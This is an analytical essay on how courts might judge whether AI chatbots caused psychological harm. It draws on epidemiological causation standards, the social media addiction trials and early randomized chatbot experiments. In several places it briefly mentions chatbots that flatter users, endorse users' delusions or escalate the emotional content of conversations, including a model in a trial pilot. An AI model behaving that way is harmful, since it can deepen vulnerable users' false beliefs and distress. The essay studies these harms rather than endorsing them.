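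Courts have since disagreed about how to treat a relative risk below 2. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of the third edition of the manual that federal judges consult on science, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) found that some courts require a doubling of risk while others treat it as a starting point. A federal judge in New Jersey declined to treat a relative risk of 2 as a "password" that settles causation, and weighed it along with the other evidence. The Kansas judge in the Zoloft case warned that even a relative risk above 2 may not be enough to prove causation.

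California law has elements of both approaches. When *Daubert* returned to the federal appeals court in 1995, the judges read California law as requiring the families to show that Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. But they added in a footnote that a plaintiff could combine a smaller relative risk with other evidence. California's state judges don't have to follow this federal reading, but OpenAI's lawyers will probably cite it.

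Other evidence can change the probability a lot. Green and colleagues describe a disease for which genes account for half the background cases, which would be 10 of the 20 expected cases in the table above. If a test shows that a sick user doesn't carry those genes, only 10 background cases remain alongside the 10 excess ones, and the probability rises from one third to one half. Any relative risk above 1.5 would then put it above one half. Psychiatry has few tests that can exclude a cause so clearly, so a plaintiff suing over a chatbot will more often have to argue that some other cause is unlikely.

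Under this rule, a small difference in the estimated relative risk can also determine whether a company owes full damages or nothing. At a relative risk of 2.1, 11 of every 21 exposed cases are excess and the company could owe full damages in all 21, while at 1.9, 9 of every 19 are excess and it could owe nothing. Some judges and scholars would rather award damages in proportion to the probability of causation. Green and colleagues reported that no court had adopted this approach for toxic substances.

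*Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) appeared on December 31, 2025, with two new scientific authors on the epidemiology chapter. Much of the chapter carried over from the previous edition, according to Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*.

### Illness that comes early

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have criticized the doubling rule for decades. Greenland called it "a methodologic error that has become a social problem" in the title of a 1999 paper, and he and Robins set out the legal consequences in *Epidemiology, Justice, and the Probability of Causation* (2000). Their main objection is that an exposure can harm people who aren't among the excess cases. If an exposure makes someone ill at 30 instead of 40, they lose ten healthy years, but a researcher who counts cases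 up to age 50 will record one case either way.

The table can illustrate this. Suppose that two unexposed people in every 10,000 become ill each year, and that the chatbot makes nobody ill who would otherwise have stayed well but shortens the wait by a third for everyone who was going to become ill. A user who would have had a first episode in year 12 has it in year 8. By the end of year 10, everyone in the exposed group who was due to become ill within 15 years has done so. That is 30 people per 10,000, compared with 20 in the unexposed group. The relative risk is 1.5 and the attributable fraction is one third, as before. But the chatbot brought forward all 30 illnesses, so the probability that it harmed each of these people is 100 percent.

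The same counts would also appear if the chatbot had no effect on 20 of the users and caused illness in 10 others who would otherwise have stayed well for life. The probability of causation would then be one third. Counting cases can't distinguish these two situations. If the groups are otherwise comparable, the attributable fraction is a minimum for the average probability of causation among the exposed cases, and the actual probability could be much higher. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* follows Greenland in arguing that a plaintiff needs a relative risk above 2 only under restrictive biological assumptions, which nobody has shown to hold for any important disease.

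Schachtman disagrees in *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (Tortini, 2015), pointing out that epidemiologists can calculate relative risk within specific periods after first exposure. This is a good answer when an exposure brings illness forward quickly. If a chatbot triggered breakdowns within days that would otherwise have come a year later, the relative risk could be very high in the first week but close to 1 over ten years. The *Cook* court limited its rule to a particular period after vaccination for a similar reason. But the method doesn't help in the example above, where the exposed group has three cases every year and the unexposed group has two. The relative risk is 1.5 in every period, even though the chatbot harmed all 30 people.

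The defense can also argue, correctly, that the plaintiff has the burden of proof and that the possibility of acceleration is not evidence that it happened. But a company that presents one third as *the* probability of causation is assuming that no acceleration occurred, which it hasn't shown either. A relative risk below 2 shouldn't defeat a claim by itself. The plaintiff would still need evidence about how the illness develops, perhaps from clinicians who have spent years following people at high risk of psychosis.

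Acceleration also affects damages. Green and colleagues note that a defendant who only hastens an injury that would have happened anyway owes less than one who causes a lifetime of injury.

### Averages and subgroups

A relative risk is an average, so a few people can have a high risk even when the average is low. Suppose that 5 percent of users are vulnerable, and that chatbot use multiplies their risk of illness by five but doesn't affect anyone else's. Suppose too that both groups would have the same rate of illness without chatbots, 20 per 10,000.

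| Users | Number | Cases expected without the chatbot | Cases with it | Relative risk | Attributable fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable | 500 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 19 | 19 | 1 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 20 | 24 | 1.2 | 17% |

If researchers study all users together, they will find a relative risk of 1.2, and a court that requires a doubling of risk will reject all 24 claims. If they study the vulnerable users separately, they will find an 80 percent probability that the AI system caused the harm to each of the five plaintiffs in that group.

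The assumption of equal baseline rates is probably wrong, since people whom a chatbot could push into psychosis are likely to be at higher risk even without it. If the vulnerable users' baseline were ten times as high, they would have 50 cases instead of 10, and the total would be 69 instead of 29, for an overall relative risk of about 2.4. An ordinary user could cite that figure in court and pass the doubling test, even though the chatbot did not harm them.

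A plaintiff needs a study of people who resemble them, and the researchers must define that subgroup before they see the results. They should define it by something documented before people started using the chatbot, such as a bipolar diagnosis or a psychotic episode. An expert who searches dozens of subgroups afterward will almost certainly find one with an alarming figure by chance.

Chatbots may also help some people, which makes the average even less informative. Imagine that 20 suicides would occur in a group without the chatbot, and that it prevents 5 of them but causes 4 others. The total is 19, so the relative risk is 0.95 and the chatbot appears mildly protective, even though it caused 4 of the deaths. A company could fairly cite the total to a regulator as evidence of overall benefit, but not as proof that the chatbot harmed nobody. The probability that the chatbot caused any given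 death is only 4 in 19, or 21 percent, so each family would need more than statistics to win.

Causes can also work together. In an example from Green and colleagues, smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10, asbestos by about 5, and the two together by 50 or more. If the combined figure is 50, a worker exposed to both would have had 10 times the baseline risk without the asbestos, so asbestos was necessary for 40 of every 50 such cancers, or 80 percent. Without the smoking, the risk would have been 5 times the baseline, so smoking was necessary for 90 percent. The shares add up to 170 percent because most of the cancers needed both causes. A defense expert who testifies that a user's depression explains 90 percent of the risk, and therefore leaves at most 10 percent for the chatbot, makes the arithmetical mistake of assuming that the shares can't add up to more than 100 percent.

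### Confounding, reverse causation and biased samples

These calculations all assume that the two groups would have had the same rate of illness if neither had used a chatbot. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable. But epidemiologists can't ethically expose people to something they believe is harmful, so most of their studies outside drug trials are observational, as the National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains.

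Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both exposure and harm and produces a misleading association. Loneliness might be such a factor. Suppose that severely lonely people develop an illness at a rate of 50 per 10,000 and everyone else at 10 per 10,000, and that chatbots have no effect on either rate. Suppose also that half of heavy users are severely lonely, compared with a tenth of non-users. Among 10,000 heavy users there will be 30 cases, 25 in severely lonely people and 5 in the rest. Among 10,000 non-users there will be 14 cases, 5 in severely lonely people and 9 in the rest. The relative risk is 2.1, which meets the doubling test even though chatbots caused none of the cases.

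Researchers can correct for loneliness by comparing lonely users with lonely non-users, whose rates of illness are identical. But they have to measure loneliness before people start using the chatbot. If the chatbot made people lonelier and that loneliness made them ill, adjusting for the later loneliness would remove part of the harm the researchers are trying to measure.

Reverse causation means that the illness leads to the exposure. Psychosis often develops over months before anyone diagnoses it. Someone who has begun to suspect that strangers are following them may ask a chatbot about it because their friends have stopped listening. If researchers count messages in the month before diagnosis, they will find heavier use among patients even if the chatbot made no difference. They can exclude the last few months of use, but that would also discard the period in which a fast-acting harm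 would occur. Causation can also run both ways, with early symptoms leading to more use and more use making the symptoms worse.

Selection bias comes from how people enter a study. A survey of an online support group for people who blame chatbots for their breakdowns will include hardly anyone who used a chatbot safely. A company's survey of its current customers can instead miss people who had a terrible experience and then stopped using the product or died.

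According to Tortini's *Bias Everywhere*, the current Reference Manual groups information bias (errors in measuring exposure or illness) with selection bias and confounding. After a suicide, relatives may search the person's phone and find hundreds of conversations with a chatbot. Nobody searches the phones of the healthy people in the comparison group, so a study that relies on families' reports will make chatbot use look more common among those who died. Publicity about lawsuits can similarly bias what patients remember. Using company logs for both groups would largely solve this problem.

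### The E-value

Researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a number, the E-value, for how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result completely. For a relative risk above 1, the formula is:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a relative risk of 2, a hidden factor could account for the whole association if it made the illness about 3.4 (2 + √2) times as likely and were also about 3.4 times as common among users as among non-users. A factor weaker in one respect would have to be stronger in the other.

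The formula comes from a limit on how much association a confounder can create. If a confounder multiplies the risk of illness by *a* and is *b* times as common among the exposed, the relative risk it can produce by itself is at most *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1). Setting *a* and *b* equal and solving for the value that produces the observed relative risk gives the E-value. In the loneliness example, *a* and *b* are both 5, so loneliness could produce a relative risk of up to 25/9, or 2.8, more than enough to explain the observed 2.1.

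An E-value of 3.4 would be reassuring in a study of a food additive and cancer, where few unmeasured factors are that strong. It is less reassuring for suicide, because a previous attempt raises the risk by far more than a factor of 3.4. Whether previous attempts could explain the link would depend on how much more common they are among heavy users. For a relative risk of 1.2, the E-value is only 1.7, so a modest difference in sleep or drinking could explain the result. Tortini's *Small Relative Risks and Causation* recounts that the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto worried about results of this size because researchers can't confidently separate relative risks between 1 and 2 from the effects of bias.

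In a court that uses the doubling rule, a defendant only has to bring the relative risk down to 2, rather than explain away the whole association. If a study found a relative risk of 2.5, the defense would apply the E-value formula to 2.5/2, or 1.25, and get about 1.8. A much weaker confounder would therefore be enough to defeat the claim, even if it left strong evidence that chatbots do some harm. The E-value also doesn't address reverse causation or biased samples, so a large one doesn't make up for either fault.

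### The Bradford Hill considerations

Deciding whether a well-measured association is causal still requires judgment. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider in *The Environment and Disease*, his 1965 address to the occupational medicine section of the Royal Society of Medicine. Hill called them viewpoints and didn't think an association had to satisfy all nine, although lawyers often call them criteria.

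| Consideration | What would count as evidence about a chatbot |
| --- | --- |
| Strength | A relative risk of 5 or 10 for a defined exposure, such as repeated replies that endorse a delusion |
| Consistency | Similar results from independent teams using different methods, populations and companies' data |
| Specificity | A rise in one condition, such as delusions about the chatbot itself, without a rise in unrelated ones |
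| Temporality | Logs and medical records showing that the harmful replies came before the first symptoms |
| Biological gradient | More illness among people who received more of the harmful replies, if they were equally healthy at the start |
| Plausibility | Experiments showing that constant agreement strengthens false beliefs, or that late-night conversations cost people sleep |
| Coherence | A fit with what psychiatrists already know about the illness and with trends in hospital admissions |
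| Experiment | Less illness after a company removes a feature, or among people randomly assigned to a version without it |
| Analogy | Known harm from something similar, such as a close companion who shares and reinforces a person's delusions |

Temporality is the only Bradford Hill criterion that is logically necessary, since a cause can't come after its effect. The others carry different weights for different exposures, and an expert who simply counts how many an association satisfies has misunderstood them. In the acetaminophen litigation, the appeals court upheld the exclusion of one expert who had applied the criteria without properly weighing them against one another.

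Specificity was never very reliable. Smoking, for example, causes many diseases. But specificity suggests a useful check for chatbot studies. If heavy users have more psychosis and also more broken bones, researchers should suspect that heavy users differ from other people in ways the study hasn't accounted for. A rise in psychosis alone would be harder to explain this way.

Defendants may argue that a causal link lacks coherence because hundreds of millions of people have started using chatbots and hospitals have not seen a surge in psychosis. This argument can rule out a large average effect, but not a small one. If a tenth of a population used chatbots heavily and their relative risk was 1.2, the total number of cases would rise by only 2 percent. Ordinary changes in diagnosis or hospital capacity could easily hide an increase that small.

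Chatbots are unusually well suited to natural experiments. When a company changes a model for all its users on the same day, individual users' health doesn't determine who gets the new version, so loneliness or early symptoms can't easily explain a sudden change in the rate of harm. Researchers could look for a jump in crisis messages after the update and a fall after the company reversed it. They would have to check that news coverage hadn't changed how people talked to the chatbot, and that the users at highest risk hadn't moved to a competitor. With these checks, the study would be more persuasive than a large survey comparing users with non-users.

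Hill illustrated analogy with thalidomide and rubella. After both had proved able to damage a fetus, he thought doctors should accept weaker evidence against another drug or virus in pregnancy. For chatbots, the obvious comparison is shared delusional disorder, in which one person takes on the delusions of someone close to them, but the comparison is imperfect because in the chatbot cases the delusion often starts with the user. Analogy may also carry less weight in court than the other considerations. The Second Circuit's acetaminophen ruling, *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026), takes its list of eight factors from the current Reference Manual, and the list omits analogy.

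When experts may start using the list is also disputed. Hill introduced it for associations that were "perfectly clear-cut" and beyond what he would attribute to chance. Tortini's *Acetaminophen Part 5* (2026) criticizes the Second Circuit for neglecting this condition, and argues that experts must rule out bias and confounding before they consider any of the nine. That goes beyond Hill's sentence, which mentions only chance, and the court did say that epidemiologists must consider bias and confounding. In practice, the order matters less than whether the expert addresses these problems at all. For chatbots, the hardest part is answering reverse causation, and an expert who discussed plausibility at length without doing so would have skipped it.

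Hill was advising people who had to decide whether to act, and he thought the evidence required for an action should depend on how much it would burden people. Slight evidence might justify withdrawing a drug for morning sickness, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up smoking. In a 1984 passage quoted in Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), Judge Jack Weinstein wrote that an agency may restrict a toxic substance when the probability of harm is very low, but a tort plaintiff must still meet the ordinary civil standard. A relative risk of 1.5 for some chatbot feature, if confirmed, could justify removing the feature and still be too low for an injured user to win damages.

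## What did the social media trials accept as proof of psychological harm?

The closest precedent for a chatbot trial is the litigation over social media. Thousands of young people, parents and school districts have sued the owners of Instagram, Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, alleging that the companies made their apps addictive and that heavy use led to depression, eating disorders, self-harm and other injuries. As in the chatbot suits, the injuries are psychological, many plaintiffs had other troubles, and most of the research is observational. Judge Carolyn Kuhl is handling the coordinated California suits in Los Angeles, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers is handling the federal suits in Oakland. Both scheduled bellwether trials, in which test cases are tried early to inform the handling of many similar claims.

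### The plaintiffs' experts in Los Angeles

The companies asked Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' general-causation experts. She admitted ten, some with limits, in an 87-page ruling in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025). She applied *Sargon* and relied heavily on *Garner*.

Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, drew on four types of study. Time-series studies track national trends, such as the sudden rise in teenage loneliness and depressive symptoms in the early 2010s. Correlational studies found more depression among adolescents who spent more hours a day on social media, especially among girls. In longitudinal studies, researchers questioned the same adolescents repeatedly and found that earlier use predicted later depression. In experiments, people randomly assigned to reduce or give up social media for two weeks or more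 became less lonely and depressed than the others. Other experts added brain scans, meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies) and the companies' internal documents.

The experiments deal with confounding best, but their participants know which group they are in, and feeling better after a break doesn't show that the break prevented a psychiatric disorder. Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist who testified for the plaintiffs, said in her deposition that nobody can run a double-blind trial of social media, and that psychiatrists without such trials look for consistent results across many weaker studies. Kuhl accepted this approach. The companies had criticized the studies one at a time, and she thought they hadn't shown that judging them together was unreliable.

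Some of the effects were small. Dimitri Christakis, a pediatrician at the University of Washington, cited a survey of American high school students in which frequent social media use was associated with a 35 percent higher risk of persistent sadness, a 21 percent higher risk of seriously considering suicide and a 16 percent higher risk of making a suicide plan. Even if these associations were entirely causal, the attributable fractions would be 26, 17 and 14 percent, far below the doubling rule's threshold of 50 percent. The survey also questioned each student only once. Christakis conceded that sadness might lead to social media use, though he thought it more likely that each feeds the other. Kuhl treated this concession as a matter for cross-examination. The doubling rule didn't arise, because it concerns specific causation.

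The companies relied on more cautious readings of the same literature. The National Academies concluded in a 2024 report that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. In a 2019 paper, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found a correlation of −0.056 between hours on social media and well-being, so hours of use accounted for about 0.3 percent of the variation in well-being between adolescents. They considered this too small to matter, while Twenge pointed out that it ran in the same direction as other studies. An average correlation this small is compatible with both views.

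The companies also used the experts' own statements against them. Eva Telzer, a neuroscientist at the University of North Carolina, had co-written a 2025 paper that called the link between social media and well-being "inconclusive." That seems to me a serious point for the defense, but Kuhl held that the jury should weigh it. The companies also claimed that Telzer had made a remark in a YouTube video, but she hadn't made it there. Kuhl wrote that such errors did not inspire confidence in their other arguments.

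Two of Kuhl's smaller rulings should help chatbot plaintiffs. She held that experts who believe "social media addiction" exists could not be excluded just because the standard psychiatric manual doesn't list it. Testimony about a condition such as "AI-related delusional disorder" might survive a similar objection if researchers can define and measure it as consistently as social media addiction. She also didn't require the experts to say how many hours count as heavy use. Telzer had defined heavy use by whether it interfered with daily life.

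### Several disorders and several products at once

Several experts had applied the Bradford Hill considerations to mental harm in general rather than separately to each condition, such as depression or eating disorders. The companies called this "transdiagnostic" and cited the 2023 acetaminophen ruling, in which Judge Cote had criticized experts for combining autism, ADHD and other conditions. Judge Kuhl found that case different. The acetaminophen families were claiming for two distinct disorders, whereas the social media plaintiffs alleged a wide range of emotional harm. Cote had also found many other faults in the experts' work. And the companies had offered no evidence that psychologists always study such conditions separately. Twenge had testified that the outcomes she studied, including depression, loneliness and unhappiness, are highly correlated.

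This reasoning is sound for loneliness and depression, but it would be much weaker for psychosis, which is rare and usually has a different course. If an expert in a chatbot case combined delusions with loneliness, the plentiful evidence on loneliness could hide the lack of evidence on delusions.

The companies also objected that the experts had treated their apps as a group. Christakis compared the apps to brands of cigarettes, which doctors warn against without testing each one. Kuhl allowed the grouping because the plaintiffs alleged that the apps shared the relevant features, and the companies had submitted little evidence that they didn't. A plaintiff must still show at trial that a particular company's product did harm. Chatbot makers that want to avoid being grouped should bring evidence of how their models differ, such as how often each one endorses a user's delusions in the same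 test conversations.

I find Kuhl's treatment of Twenge's Bradford Hill analysis less convincing. In *Onglyza*, the Court of Appeal faulted an expert who failed to weigh the nine considerations against one another. Kuhl held that Twenge didn't need to weigh them explicitly because she had found that all nine supported causation, and the companies hadn't shown that her method was unreliable on any of them. This is awkward because an expert who claims that all nine support causation may have less to explain than one who admits that specificity is weak.

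### The testimony Kuhl excluded

The only expert Kuhl excluded entirely was Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats young people who self-harm and had served on Meta's advisory board on suicide and self-injury. Rubaek hadn't written a report or reviewed the literature systematically, and the plaintiffs couldn't explain how she had concluded that features such as notifications cause self-harm. Kuhl accepted that Rubaek could diagnose individual patients and discuss what had contributed to their injuries, but thought that judging how a design feature affects adolescents in general required different expertise. Psychiatrists who have treated several patients for delusions involving chatbots would face the same objection if they based an opinion on general causation only on that experience.

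Kuhl also stopped experts from testifying about the companies' states of mind. Gary Goldfield, a Canadian psychologist, could discuss internal documents that agreed with his findings, but could not tell jurors what the companies "knew or should have known." Bagot could not testify about what the companies had intended.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer who had surveyed Instagram users about harms, was allowed to testify about what he saw at the company and how features such as infinite scroll encourage excessive use, but not to give an expert opinion that this use caused depression or eating disorders. Under this approach, former employees of AI companies could probably give useful testimony about how a chatbot became sycophantic, but not about whether it caused a user's medical condition.

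### Separating design from content

The companies' main argument was that the experts had to separate the effect of the apps' design from the effect of the content, and that none had done so. They based this on Section 230, which generally protects a company from liability for publishing harmful content, such as Instagram videos that promote self-injury, even if the content made a teenager ill. Their lawyers asked Bagot whether she knew of any study that had shown two groups the same posts while varying the features. She couldn't name one offhand, and said that features and content were intertwined.

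Kuhl rejected the argument mainly on legal grounds. Section 230 bars claims that seek to hold a company liable for publishing content or failing to remove it, but it does not bar every claim in which content is a but-for cause of the injury. People would not use social media without content, so content is a but-for cause of almost all harm from it, and a rule that excluded such harm would bar almost every claim. The plaintiffs had to prove that the app's design or operation was a substantial factor in the harm, but the experts did not have to show that content was harmless.

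Kuhl compared the jury's task to that in an ordinary employment case. A woman who was wrongfully fired says she was too depressed to go out for six months, and her former employer points out that she was also getting divorced. Jurors have to decide how much of the depression the firing caused. Kuhl acknowledged that separating the effects of design from those of content might not be easy, but she thought it was the same kind of task.

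Kuhl also made a weaker, scientific argument. Many of the studies found harm without recording what participants had watched, and she thought this tended to suggest that the harm came from design features common to all the apps. But a study that didn't record content can't show that content is irrelevant. Suppose 1,000 teenagers use an app heavily, 50 of them see posts promoting extreme dieting, and 20 of those 50 develop an eating disorder because of the posts. A researcher who recorded only hours of use would find 20 extra cases among heavy users and, following Kuhl's reasoning, would attribute them to the design. To test her inference, researchers would have to vary one feature, such as autoplay or visible counts of likes, while people saw similar posts. The companies have the technical means to run such experiments at scale.

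The legal line is also unclear where an algorithm chooses the posts. If an app sends a girl hundreds of dieting videos because she lingered on similar ones, its design has arguably harmed her, even though strangers made every video. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 immunity covers such recommendations. In 2024 the court in Philadelphia held that it did not cover TikTok's, because they were the company's own expression. In 2025 the court in Richmond applied the immunity to Facebook's algorithm.

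### When the company's own model writes the words

Section 230 protects a company only from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Under the statute, anyone even partly responsible for creating information counts as a provider of it. If ChatGPT tells a user that his neighbors are spying on him, OpenAI's model wrote that sentence, so the immunity probably doesn't apply. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, but his remark wasn't a ruling.

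If that is right, a chatbot plaintiff doesn't have to separate out the harm done by content. The chatbot's reply can itself be the exposure, and jurors can read it and consider how it affected the user. A social media jury has to assess the effect of infinite scroll while trying not to blame the company for the content the plaintiff saw.

Some of the old problem would remain, because a chatbot may quote a web page that someone else wrote, and users create many of Character.AI's characters. Defendants will also argue that the user's prompts shaped the reply, as when someone asks for a bleak story and gets one. Defendants who lost Section 230 protection could still raise a First Amendment defense, so plaintiffs would probably continue to plead design defects.

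General causation may be harder to prove for chatbots than for social media. Everyone who opens Instagram gets roughly the same feed features, so a study of heavy Instagram users is largely a study of people exposed to those features. The experts in Judge Kuhl's court could therefore rely on many studies of use. Chatbot users get different replies from one another, so an expert would need studies that recorded those replies.

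### The federal cases and Breathitt County

The Breathitt County School District in rural Kentucky brought the first case set for trial in Oakland. It wanted the companies to pay its costs of dealing with students' mental health. On February 9, 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case for the companies without a trial (*Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She then ruled on the general-causation experts (docket no. 2857), and the case was still due to go to trial in June.

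On March 30 she limited the companies' experts in a pretrial order listed on the docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She excluded three opinions from two defense experts, which prevented the companies from presenting expert testimony that social media isn't harmful to children, according to the Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). She allowed some testimony related to content.

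Rule 702 applies to both parties' experts, though such a ruling may look one-sided. An expert who testifies that a product is harmless is making a scientific claim and needs studies capable of supporting it. A study that finds no harm may have been too small to detect it. Even without such testimony, a defendant can usually still argue that the plaintiff has failed to prove harm. If OpenAI called an expert to say that its chatbot doesn't cause suicidal thinking, plaintiffs could ask whether any of the expert's studies had enough participants to detect even a doubling of such a rare outcome.

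The Breathitt school district's case settled before reaching a jury. YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled first, and Meta followed on May 21, less than four weeks before the trial date, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). *Schools' $27M Social Media Settlement* (Levine, 2026) puts the total at $27 million: $9 million from Meta, $8 million each from Snap and TikTok, and about $2 million from YouTube. The deal covers only Breathitt, one of about 1,200 districts with similar claims (Fortune, 2026).

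A school district has one advantage over an injured student: it claims for the total cost of counselors and disrupted classes, so its experts can try to apply an average effect to the whole student body. They don't have to identify which students would have been well without Instagram. A relative risk of 1.35 makes it hard for an individual plaintiff to prove that Instagram caused their injury, but it could represent a large cost for a district with thousands of students.

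### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The first bellwether case to reach a verdict was in Kuhl's court. The plaintiff, Kaley G.M. (K.G.M. in court papers), was a 20-year-old Californian who said that social media had addicted her as a child and worsened her depression and suicidal thoughts. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, leaving Meta, which owns Instagram, and YouTube as the defendants.

Kaley testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that as a child she was on social media all day long. YouTube's lawyers responded with usage data indicating that she had averaged about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of brief videos, since the feature began. Shorts didn't reach American users until she was about 15, so the figure is weak evidence of how much she used YouTube as a child.

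Meta's lawyers concentrated on Kaley's family and medical records. They used her text messages and testimony to describe a volatile home and a troubled relationship with her mother, and told jurors she had been bullied. They stressed that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. One clinician, Thomas Suberman, recalled that her main difficulties were conflicts with other people. But another former therapist, Victoria Burke, testified that Kaley's social media use and her sense of self were closely connected. The Stanford psychiatrist Anna Lembke, one of the ten experts Kuhl had admitted, testified that the apps are addictive. Meta's lawyers emphasized that scientists disagree about whether social media addiction exists.

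If a therapist's notes don't mention social media, that is only moderately good evidence that it did no harm. Therapists record what patients raise and what they think to ask about, and in 2019 few asked teenagers about infinite scroll. The omission does show that nobody treating the plaintiff at the time saw the apps as the main problem. Chatbot defendants will probably also argue that a chatbot did no harm because the user's medical records don't mention it, including when the user never told a doctor about the conversations.

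Under California law, Kaley's difficult childhood did not defeat her claim, because the companies' negligence needed only to be a substantial factor in her harm. In her 2025 ruling, Kuhl cited a state appellate decision, *Shirvanyan v. Los Angeles Community College District* (2020), for the rule that jurors may set damages for emotional distress without expert testimony. A mother, for example, can describe how and when her daughter stopped sleeping. Plaintiffs generally still need an expert to establish the cause of a psychiatric illness, because that is beyond most jurors' experience.

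On March 25, 2026, the jurors answered yes to all seven questions about each company. They found on the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to Kaley. They also found that Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users wouldn't realize it, that Meta failed to warn them adequately when a reasonable company would have, and that this failure was also a substantial factor in causing her harm. The jurors gave the same answers about YouTube on the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026).

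The jury voted 10–2, and a California civil verdict needs nine of twelve jurors. It assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. It awarded $6 million in damages, half compensatory and half punitive.

The verdict is weak scientific evidence. The forms refer only to "harm," without naming a disorder, so one juror may have been thinking of depression and another of lost sleep. Nobody asked the jurors which feature was responsible or how large the effect was. They must have believed that Instagram and YouTube can harm at least some children, but they based that view on one woman's history and on studies that lawyers had selected, and another jury might have disagreed. The 70/30 split divides legal responsibility between the two companies and doesn't measure what caused her illness. Because the shares add up to 100 percent, they leave out her family life, which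 the jurors could still have considered a cause.

The verdict is better evidence about how trials work than about whether the apps caused harm. Ten jurors heard that the science was disputed, that the plaintiff had serious problems at home and that her therapists had not blamed the apps, and still found causation. Chatbot companies preparing for trial in the same state have good reason to worry about this result.

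Meta and YouTube asked for a new trial or for judgment in their favor despite the verdict (MyNewsLA, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). The judge refused in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). A California judge can overturn a verdict outright only if no substantial evidence supports it, so the judge could refuse to do so without agreeing with the ten jurors. Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026; ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). They seem likely to raise Section 230 again, and the appeals court could then reconsider Kuhl's distinction between design and content. In August, a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's separate attempt to use Section 230 to stop the states' case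 (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order*, 2026).

### The R.K.C. case

The second Los Angeles bellwether case ended before trial. R.K.C., a minor from Florida, alleged that the apps' design had encouraged compulsive use and contributed to his mental health problems. KRDO reported that he settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap on undisclosed terms. On July 22, days before jury selection, he dropped his claims against Meta, which paid him nothing.

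Meta said that discovery showed R.K.C. had averaged less than 10 minutes a day on Facebook and Instagram and had created most of the accounts at issue six months before he sued, according to the Daily Journal's *Florida minor drops Meta claims days before bellwether trial* (2026). His lawyers didn't address those figures in their statement. They said that the litigation had been successful overall, that he was worried about enduring a weeks-long trial, and that he wanted to focus on his recovery.

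No court ruled on Meta's version of the facts. If it is accurate, the plaintiff's low use and the timing of that use both weakened the case. The timing was the bigger problem, because accounts opened six months before a lawsuit can't have caused an illness that began earlier. Low daily use is easier to explain, since an expert can argue that a few minutes at bedtime do harm, as one of Kuhl's witnesses did, and an average can conceal a short period of very heavy use. More than 3,300 similar lawsuits were pending when R.K.C. withdrew, according to Novak Jones, and usage records will probably eliminate some of those too. Lawyers for chatbot plaintiffs have the same reason to check the chat logs carefully before they choose a test case.

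## What do experiments show about chatbots changing what people believe, feel and do?

The experts in the social media trials had few experiments on specific design features, partly because only the companies could easily vary them. Chatbots are easier to study because a researcher can make a language model more flattering or more distant with a few lines of instructions, then compare how people respond. Since early 2025, several teams have run randomized experiments with hundreds or thousands of volunteers. These experiments address the middle link of the causal chain, from what the system did to what the user believed, felt or chose. They are good evidence that chatbots can shift attitudes and attachments, usually by a small amount. None has shown that a chatbot made anyone mentally ill.

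### What random assignment settles

Random assignment spreads lonely people and people with early symptoms roughly evenly across the groups. This addresses confounding and reverse causation, but only for whatever the researchers assigned. If they assign a chatbot and let people decide how long to use it, any finding about time spent is still observational.

Trials of this size can't detect rare illnesses. Suppose that 2 people in 10,000 have a first psychotic episode each year, the background rate in the earlier hypothetical study. In a four-week trial of 2,000 people, researchers would expect 0.03 cases. Even if the chatbot multiplied the risk by ten, they would most likely see none.

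Researchers also have a duty to remove the dangers they notice, which are the ones a court most wants to know about. In a pilot for a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) noticed the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations. They rewrote its instructions to prevent this, so the main trial couldn't measure how such escalation affects people.

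### Mood and loneliness

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the first large trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

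In the trial's most alarming result, people who used the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. But the volunteers chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, which helps, but someone whose life got worse in the second week might have used the chatbot more for that reason. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang and colleagues, 2025) lists the two research questions that the team registered in advance, which were about voices and topics rather than time spent.

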